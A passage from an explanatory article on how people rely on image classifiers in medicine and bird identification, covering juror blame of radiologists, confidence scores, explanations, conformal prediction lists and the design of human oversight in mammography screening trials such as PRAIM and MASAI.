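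Each person read one of five versions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the AI either flagged the abnormality or also missed it, and some of these versions gave the AI's error rate. When the AI missed the abnormality, the rate given was a *false omission rate* of 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it leaves unflagged contain the abnormality. When the AI flagged it, the rate given was a *false discovery rate* of 50%, meaning that half of its flags are false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

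| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged a problem and the radiologist dismissed it, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly protect the radiologist. Learning the error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the drops were only about 6 and 7 points, which could easily be due to chance if the groups were roughly equal in size, with about 136 people each.

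Bernstein suspects people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Jurors who assume this will think only a careless radiologist could disagree with the AI. The effect of the error rate fits his explanation.

Some of the extra blame is reasonable, however, because a radiologist who has seen a flag has had a warning that a radiologist working alone has not. A 50% false discovery rate is also an odd reason to blame her so much less. If half of the flags for brain bleeds are right, each one is an excellent reason to look again. The figure helps her only because jurors had apparently assumed that far more of the flags were right.

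Reading the scan a second time seems to reduce the blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same group, in which 282 people read about the brain bleed. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had not met her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the flag. That 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, though the participants were different.

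The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the second reading did not help the patient. Jurors may have taken it as a sign of care, which the question asked about. They may also have given her credit for forming an opinion before she saw the flag. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two versions differed in both the number of readings and their order.

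### Who should pay

Doctors' organisations want others to bear some of this liability. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA thinks the hospital or insurer should be responsible for harmful errors. The AMA's framework, reported in October in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), also targets indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses.

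The AMA's concern about contracts has some basis. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because physicians appear to control the technology. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving the other way and holding companies responsible for what their systems do.

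A liability shield of the kind the AMA proposes would mainly help doctors who follow a wrong answer from the AI. The radiologists in the mock trials instead rejected a correct one. Because the software had not injured anyone, the shield might not cover them. If it didn't, doctors would have even more reason to go along with a flag they doubt, since following the AI would become safer and disagreeing with it would remain as risky as before. Disclosing performance data could help more, because a radiologist's lawyer could then tell the jury how often the software is wrong.

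### Do doctors follow AI to protect themselves?

Baird believes doctors already have an incentive not to disagree with AI. If they disagree and are wrong, he told Penn State, "this will be used against you". This incentive can change medical decisions only if jurors blame doctors more for disagreeing with AI, doctors expect them to, and that expectation sometimes outweighs a doctor's own reading of the image. The mock trials provide good evidence only for the first of these conditions.

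Even that evidence comes from individuals who read a short scenario, whereas a real jury hears competing experts and discusses the case before deciding. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, although lawyers presumably settle with a jury's likely verdict in mind. Fear of a lawsuit can also be useful, since when it makes a radiologist take another look at a flag, she will sometimes find the bleed. It does harm when she has looked carefully, still thinks the flag is false, and orders another scan anyway. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine", but none of these experiments measured what doctors do.

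The interviews offer a little evidence from practice. A few of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants had seen colleagues accept the software's decision over their own. They attributed this to too much trust in the tool or to how easy it is to click and move on, and did not mention lawsuits. Several firmly held clinicians responsible for mistakes and did not see this as a problem. Of the radiologists Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed, nine were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors, four were unsure who should, and four would hold developers responsible, especially for AI that works without supervision. Seven worried about relying too much on AI, mostly in the future, while one expected to become more alert to catch its mistakes.

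These people worked in Europe and did not face American juries, so their lack of concern is weak evidence about doctors in the United States. But doctors can over-rely on advice without fearing lawsuits. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, some physicians followed advice they seemed to doubt, although no patient could sue them. A doctor who follows a flag she doubts may be protecting herself, or she may doubt her own reading of the image more.

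An experiment could separate the effects of liability and trust by giving radiologists the same flagged scans and telling only half of them that the flags will stay in the patient's record. If that half recalled more patients but estimated the same chance of disease as the others, the difference in recalls would be due to liability rather than trust.

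## What the screen shows: scores, explanations and lists of possible answers

Developers can show a confidence score, an explanation or a list of other possible answers next to the system's answer. Unlike the maker's reputation, these can change from photo to photo, so they could help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Any of them can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Confidence scores

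A confidence score is normally the classifier's top softmax score, sometimes rescaled to improve its calibration. Developers show it so that people will trust the classifier more on some images than on others. Eight of the 20 Merlin users interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) asked for a confidence display, before the interviewers had shown them any explanations. One said they couldn't gauge how correct an answer was without a percentage. Another wanted a broader answer in doubtful cases, such as "this bird is in the wren family".

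A score is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if the user has something better to do when it is low. For example, if an app gives 60 of 100 photos a score of 95% and the other 40 a score of 60%, and both scores are calibrated, it will be right about roughly 57 of the first group and 24 of the second. The score can help a user who has a more accurate way to identify the 40 low-scoring photos.

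| | Score of 95% | Score of 60% | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| App is right | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| User alone is right | 42 | 28 | 70 |

A user who accepts the app's high-scoring answers and judges the other 40 photos herself gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, more than she or the app would get alone. But if the photos that are hard for the app are also hard for her, and she gets only 20 of those 40 right, she gets 77 right overall, fewer than if she had accepted all the app's answers.

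In a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence scores made them follow it more selectively but did not make their predictions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people need knowledge the model lacks to benefit from knowing when its confidence is low.

Overconfident scores remove the benefit even when they rank the photos correctly. If the app displayed 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 60%, a user who knows that she is right 70% of the time would never overrule it and would get 81 photos right instead of 85. She could learn that "90%" really means 60% only if she found out which answers were wrong. Scores that point to the wrong answer do more damage. When Tschandl and colleagues altered a skin classifier's scores to favor wrong answers, doctors did worse than they had alone.

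### How software explains a label

A score doesn't show why the system gave an answer. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation for this purpose, and four are common for images.

A *heatmap* colours the parts of the photo that contributed most to the label. A popular method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. The method calculates how much the label's score would rise if the values in a grid rose, uses that as the grid's weight $\alpha_k$, and adds the grids together:

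$$\text{heatmap} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM then stretches its grid over the photo. The grid is often only 7 squares by 7, so the coloured area may cover the whole bird. Another method, BagNet, scores small patches of the photo separately and adds up the scores to choose the label. Its heatmap shows the scores that produced the label, whereas Grad-CAM analyses a network after it has chosen one.

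*Similar examples* are training photos that the network represents in nearly the same way as the user's photo. *Concepts* are named features, such as "striped chest", that the software reports as present or absent. *Part-by-part matches* pair a region of the user's photo with a *prototype*, a small piece of a training photo that the model treats as typical of a species. One such model, ProtoPNet, learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of the user's photo most similar to each prototype and picks the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities.

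### What Merlin users wanted

Kim and colleagues showed the Merlin users all four kinds of explanation for three of the app's real answers. One answer was right, one was a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake people would not make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the explanations themselves.

| Explanation | What participants liked | What they disliked |
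|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Quick to take in | Ten found it too coarse or uninformative |
| Similar examples | Easy to understand and to compare with one's own photo | Eight thought they said little, for instance about which features mattered |
| Concepts | Close to how birders identify birds and teach each other | Four found them overwhelming, and some concepts, such as "long beak", were too general |
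| Part-by-part matches | Visual and specific, and the favourite of 14 participants | Cluttered, and some parts, such as feet, rarely distinguish species |

Seven participants planned to use explanations to decide when to believe the app. Fourteen hoped to learn from them and get better at identifying birds on their own. Several wanted to know how to take photos that the app could identify more easily, which a heatmap could not show them. But two worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong name would lead people to hold on to it.

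The interviewers showed a heatmap that had no connection with Merlin's calculation, and said so. One participant thought it showed why Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, because it did not highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes the two species. The participant may have been speaking hypothetically, but the remark shows how easily people can find a reason for an error in an explanation that contains no information about it. Two participants who knew the research on explanations asked whether real explanations would reflect how the app works.

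### Believing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project at Princeton, tested whether explanations help people choose, which preferences do not show. It recruited 950 people online for 19 experiments of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photo and an explanation of the classifier's label, and said whether they thought the label was right. Many of the photos were of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanation. In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the right one.

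| Method | Right labels believed | Wrong labels believed | Right label picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet (part matches) | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree (part matches in a decision tree) | 66% | 63% | 34% |

The last column covers only photos that the classifier labelled correctly, and guessing would score 25%. When the classifier was wrong, people picked the true label 26% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 32% of the time with BagNet heatmaps.

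Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe a classifier whether or not it is right. Their experiments cannot establish that explanations cause the belief, because no group judged labels without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the labels did not include species names. People may tend to answer "yes" whatever they see. The results do show that participants were poor at using the explanations to tell right labels from wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, they believed right labels only five percentage points more often than wrong ones.

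*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how Kim and colleagues tested part matches. They asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable, and hid the similarity scores that the models use. The objection has some merit, but the researchers simplified the displays because pilot participants could not cope with the full versions, and the ProtoTree model alone has 511 decision points. An explanation too complicated for a patient volunteer would not help a birder in the field either.

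Participants nevertheless valued explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. A forager who gave up that much accuracy for a heatmap would be much worse off.

Some bird species look so alike that photos do little to help users tell them apart. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that most often misled its participants. Twenty-one users failed to reject the label when a classifier that works by finding similar photos mistook California gulls for western gulls.

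### Boxes on chest X-rays

The people in those experiments were mostly novices. In 2022, another team tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they believed was an AI, and the advice was wrong for two of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's. Radiologists on the team had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

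When the advice was right, physicians with boxes diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for physicians with the typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice sooner when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box shows a radiologist where to look, which saves time, but she still has to decide whether the shadow inside it is pneumonia.

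The advice also carried a confidence score, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right. The score made no significant difference to how useful physicians said the advice was, but it seemed to change how they used the boxes. When the advice was right, the boxes helped non-radiologists only if the score was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Every group saw explanations, so the study compares two displays but does not show what either adds to a diagnosis alone.

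Another chest X-ray experiment, with 85 healthcare practitioners, compared heatmaps with written explanations. Written explanations alone led to a lot of over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, possibly because practitioners could then see whether the text described the right part of the lung.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the label is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied wrong advice but largely neglected wrong explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one experiment that did test them, by having people identify birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made the participants less accurate, particularly the non-experts.

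The experimenters used a short test to divide that experiment's 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant named 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's label and an explanation. The label was right for six birds and wrong for six, and in both cases half of the explanations contained a mistake. The explanation was a sentence about the bird's features for some participants and the three most similar training photos for others. The experimenters counted the photos as correct if they showed the species the AI had named.

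By that definition, a correct explanation can support a wrong answer. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave it another name, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if the three photos all showed the species the AI had named, compared with 57% if the photos didn't match the AI's label. In some of the mismatched cases, the photos showed the correct species, as when the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler but displayed three Tennessee warblers.

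A mismatch between the label and the photos can therefore be a useful warning. But it did harm when the label was correct, because non-experts who had misidentified a bird adopted the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often than when the photos matched. Mistakes in the written explanations did not significantly affect either kind of decision.

The experimenters also varied the wording of the explanations. Some said "definitely" or "clearly", and others said "might be" or "appears to be". The wording had no significant effect on reliance, although 31 participants said afterwards that it should reflect the AI's confidence. In the experiment the wording did not reflect the AI's confidence, so paying attention to it would not have helped participants.

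*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a similar experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of an AI's written explanations. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, both while they had the AI and when they later worked alone. This is what the two Merlin users had feared.

### Concepts that the user can correct

A mistake in an explanation could be useful if the user could correct it. *Concept bottleneck models* allow this. One part of the model, $g$, detects concepts in the image $x$, and a second part, $f$, computes the label $y$ from those concepts alone:

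$$y = f(g(x))$$

If the software has missed a striped chest, the user can switch that concept on, and $f$ then recalculates the label.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person saw ten photos, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used six concepts, including a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The figures marked "about" are derived from the others, and rounding could shift them by several points.

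| What participants saw | Accuracy on all photos | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group that saw only a label did not. The three groups with help did not differ significantly from each other. Nearly all of the benefit came from photos the model got right. On photos it got wrong, visible concepts don't seem to have helped people. Editable ones may have helped a little, but the differences on those photos could be due to chance.

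People used the editing feature sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But 30 of the 86 people who could edit never did. Excluding those 30 raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly higher than that of the group shown only a label. People who edit are presumably more diligent, which may explain part of that result. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel study with emails, though diligence might help more with sparrows than with emails.

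The active editors, who had seen the system's mistakes in detail, were also less inclined than people shown only a label to agree that it could outperform a novice. A developer who judged the display by trust ratings alone might have dropped the version whose active users did best.

### Do explanations mislead people or help them check?

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Many think explanations mainly make answers more persuasive. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "white box paradox", in which a system's explanations lead people to trust its wrong advice. A milder view is that explanations often have no effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that an AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding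 explanations helped further. Participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and about equally well with or without explanations.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, and that most explanations do not make checking much easier. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did without an explanation. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. A route drawn through a maze is almost an ideal explanation, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

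Both sides can be right, because an explanation can affect the decision to check in more than one way. Under the checking rule, a user should check if $d(1-p)L > c$. An explanation that makes checking quicker lowers $c$, and one that reveals errors raises $d$, so either should lead to more or better checks. But an explanation that merely looks competent raises the user's estimate of $p$, and she then sees less reason to check.

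Three comparisons from the experiments with X-rays, sparrows and emails show the difference. In the parallel study, which used the emails, 363 people were given concepts such as "time pressure" to help them judge whether messages were fraudulent.

| Change of display | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: from a typical image to boxes | 85% to 93% | 26% to 24% |
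| Sparrows: from a label to a label with concepts | 85% to 90% | about 55% to about 50% |
| Emails: from a label to a label with concepts | about 88% to about 87% | 55% to 68% |

With X-rays and perhaps with sparrows, the richer display made people follow the AI more often, which helped only when the AI was right. With emails, it made them better at rejecting wrong labels, with almost no downside. The only statistically significant gains were on X-rays when the advice was right and on emails when the label was wrong, and the email gain was barely significant.

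The email result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument. Most people know what a normal email looks like, so they can judge both whether a message creates time pressure and whether that is suspicious. Someone who has never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow can see whether its chest has stripes but has to rely on the model to know what the stripes mean. Editable concepts partly help, because the model recalculates the label when the user edits them. The results with similar photos fit the more pessimistic view, since three photos that match a wrong label make it look more convincing without giving the user a way to test it.

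Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. This standard is hard to meet for images. A heatmap over a whole bird does not meet it, but an explanation that matches the white eyebrow in a photo to a marsh wren's might, if the user knows that house wrens have none.

### Lists of possible answers

Instead of defending one answer, software can show every answer that it cannot reasonably exclude. Many apps list the top three or five labels, but a list of fixed length is too long for easy photos and may be too short for hard ones. *Conformal prediction* adjusts the length to the photo. It guarantees that a chosen share of the lists, such as 80%, will contain the right answer. It works with any classifier and goes as follows:

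1. Collect $n$ *calibration images* with known labels, which the developers did not use in training.
2. For each one, calculate $s_i = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the score the classifier gave to the true label. A large $s_i$ means that the classifier did badly.
3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, $\alpha$.
4. Sort the $s_i$ from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up. Call it $q$.
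5. For a new photo, list every label whose score is at least $1 - q$.

Suppose the classifier gave the true labels of nine calibration photos scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The values of $s_i$ are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For the list to miss the true label at most 20% of the time, $q$ is the value at position $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.70. The app should therefore list every label that scores at least 0.30.

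| New photo | Scores | List |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Chiffchaff 0.85, willow warbler 0.10 | Chiffchaff |
| Legs hidden | Willow warbler 0.48, chiffchaff 0.41, wood warbler 0.08 | Willow warbler, chiffchaff |
| Distant blur | No label above 0.25 | Empty |

An empty list is awkward, but it shows the user that the photo is unusual. An app could prompt the user for another photo or give a broader answer, such as "a warbler".

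The guarantee rests on a simple argument. If the new photo is the same kind of photo as the nine others, its own value of $s$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the eight smallest with a probability of 8/10, and in that case the true label is on the list. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{true label is on the list}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The scores do not have to be calibrated. If they are poor, the lists just get longer.

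### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over all photos. If 90% of photos are of common birds and their lists contain the right name 85% of the time, lists for rare birds could contain it only 35% of the time and the average would still be 80%. This matters even more in cancer screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so a program that always lists only "normal" satisfies a 99% guarantee while missing every cancer. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately for images with and without cancer, if they have enough of both.

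The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration photos. The true share for a particular app would typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points with only nine photos, and by about one point with 1,000.

Most importantly, the new photo and the calibration photos must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. So does a species the classifier has no label for, since no list can then include the right answer, though the list may still be short and look precise.

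Users can unknowingly break the assumption. People tend to open a bird app when they cannot name the bird. If the developers calibrated the app on all sorts of photos, including many easy ones, the lists people see will omit the right name more often than promised.

### Do lists help people decide?

Even when a list contains the right answer, the user has to pick it out. If she picks at random from three names, she will be right at most a third of the time. The list helps if she can tell the three apart, and it makes checking much easier because she can compare three species in a field guide instead of hundreds.

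*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people did better with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. The length of a conformal list shows the user how hard the case is, which may partly explain the difference.

Conformal lists did less well in a large online experiment on image labelling, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), which compared them with a single label and with a fixed number of top labels. On easy images, the conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short. The guarantee may fail for such images, so users apparently benefited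 more from seeing the alternatives than from the guarantee itself. The participants in these trials were not specialists making decisions about patients.

### An uncertainty display for mammograms

Radiologists tried a related display in research presented at the 2026 Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) conference. The software assigns each mammogram to one of three zones. In one zone the AI's positive result counts as reliable, and in another its negative result does. In the third, uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026) reports the results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*

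| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value (share of cleared women without cancer) | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives a sensitivity of 93% with three zones. Specificity, positive predictive value and a measure of overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI displays and unassisted reading.

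These gains are large, but they come from an unusual set of images. When readers worked without assistance, about a third of the women they cleared had cancer, whereas only 0.6% of all women in German screening have it. The test set must therefore have contained a high proportion of cancers, and readers were probably more alert than usual.

The comparison appears to measure how well radiologists read mammograms with each display, and is weaker evidence about how they relied on the AI. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, thinks the display could support "more selective rather than uniform reliance on AI". Confirming that would require data on how often readers followed the AI in each zone and whether they still rejected its errors in the zones marked reliable. Hall does not report these data or the number of readers or mammograms. Bahl says that larger reader studies and tests in more varied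 populations are needed.

The value of showing uncertainty depends largely on the errors the AI makes in cases it does not mark as uncertain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that used an AI's uncertainty to decide which examinations radiologists needed to read. Applied to more than 40,000 past examinations, the method would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of cancers found. Because the study used past examinations, it did not test how people respond to an uncertainty display.

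AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a clear example of a confident error by an AI. Two radiologists read a 52-year-old woman's mammogram. One saw nothing wrong and the other found it suspicious. After further discussion they recalled her, and she turned out to have an early cancer of the milk ducts. The AI would not have recalled her, and its prediction counted as certain by the study's measure.

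## Designing oversight around how people rely on the system

That woman owed her early diagnosis to human readers, since the AI would have dismissed her mammogram. Hospitals, schools and lawmakers count on people catching such errors when they put a human reviewer in charge of a classifier. Their argument runs:

1. The reviewer can spot the classifier's errors.
2. She has the time and a reason to look for them.
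3. She may overrule the classifier.
4. She and the classifier make their errors on different images.
5. So the two together make fewer errors than the classifier alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a reviewer can also overturn right answers.

### How a reviewer can add nothing

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong labels but also overturns 2% of the right ones. The last column shows what happens if the hospital buys a better classifier and she keeps behaving the same way.

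| | Classifier gets 50 wrong | Classifier gets 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels she corrects (40%) | 20 | 4 |
| Right labels she overturns (2%) | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors left | 49 | about 26 |

With the first classifier, all her work removes one error. With the better one, she more than doubles the number of errors. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of images, and she corrects a share $c$ of its errors and overturns a share $w$ of its right answers, she reduces the number of errors only when

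$$c\,e > w\,(1-e)$$

$c$ has to be more than 19 times $w$ at an error rate of 5%, and more than 99 times $w$ at 1%. A reviewer therefore needs to overrule a good classifier much less readily than a poor one.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If the 20 labels she corrected were missed cancers and the 19 she made wrong led to unnecessary recalls, most people would be glad of her work. The German screening study PRAIM gives an idea of the trade-off. In the group of women whose radiologists used AI, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. Checking the software's "normal" tags led to about 94 recalls without cancer for every cancer found.

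### Testing the premises

The experiments on wrong suggestions cast doubt on whether reviewers can spot errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for most mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Radiologists also have little time or motive to search carefully through images tagged as normal. In PRAIM, they spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. Part of the difference makes sense, since the tagged images were presumably easier. But if a radiologist read 5,000 examinations a year, with the same share tagged as normal, a cancer would come to light among the tagged ones about once every two and a half years, and few people can search carefully for something they find so rarely.

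PRAIM also provides weak evidence that the tag itself made readers less careful. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classified as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one radiologist used the viewer. But radiologists chose when to use the viewer, the numbers are small, and those who used it recalled slightly more of these women, which is hard to reconcile with carelessness.

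Reviewers usually have the formal power to overrule the classifier, but doing so can be risky for them. The mock jurors, for instance, blamed a radiologist more when she had dismissed a correct flag. A decision to overrule also has to reach whoever acts on the classifier's output, and in the Baltimore County case below it did not.

There is better evidence that people and software err on different images. In PRAIM, the software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whose images a radiologist had just read as clear, while radiologists found 20 cancers that the software had tagged as normal. The software may therefore oversee radiologists better than they oversee it, at least when searching thousands of normal images for a rare cancer.

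### Ways of dividing the work

How much a hospital or an app depends on each premise varies with how it divides the work.

| Arrangement | How it works | How reliance can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | The person commits to an answer, then sees the software's | She may cling to a wrong answer or abandon a right one |
| Independent readers | Person and software answer separately, and a group settles disagreements | Nobody looks again when both make the same mistake |
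| Sorting by risk | The software's score determines how many people look | A single reader sees most images and expects to find nothing |
| Handing over uncertain cases | The software decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest | Nobody sees its confident errors |
| Refusing some uses | The software gives no answer to certain questions | The person may turn to a worse source |

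Designers often recommend that people answer before seeing the AI's answer, to reduce automation bias. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first therefore seems to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It also doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since the doctors in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment answered first and still did worse after seeing altered scores.

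Using the AI as an independent reader postpones the problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The people at the conference still have to decide how to treat an examination that only the AI flagged.

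A screening programme that sorts images by risk can reserve the second human reading for the most suspicious ones. Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. They report that if only the images the AI scored as high-risk had gone to a second human reader, the programme would have needed about 70% fewer human readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Because the analysis used past examinations, it has to assume that radiologists would read the same way under the new arrangement, which studies of reliance give reason to doubt.

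Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. These estimates assume that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. But by the study's counts, about 16 of every 1,000 remaining examinations would have contained cancer instead of 6, which should make radiologists less likely to miss it, so the estimated detection rate may be too low in that respect. However, nobody would have found the 20 cancers among the "normal" examinations, and a failure of the software in that group could go unnoticed for years.

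Withholding an answer suits uses in which the person can't check it and a mistake could be fatal. A mushroom app can name a mushroom without saying whether it is edible. A novice forager shouldn't eat the mushroom anyway, so she loses little, provided she doesn't infer edibility from the name or ask a chatbot instead. There also needs to be a fallback for when the system gives no answer. In a Swedish screening trial, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and two radiologists read those in the usual way.

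### MASAI: what a whole arrangement achieved

That trial is MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. It is the best test so far of a complete division of work, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, trial paper, describe the procedure for the AI group:

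1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It was set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but it kept the marks hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of her reading.
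4. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The table combines results from the two papers. The numbers of women recalled without cancer are calculated from the other rows.

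| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
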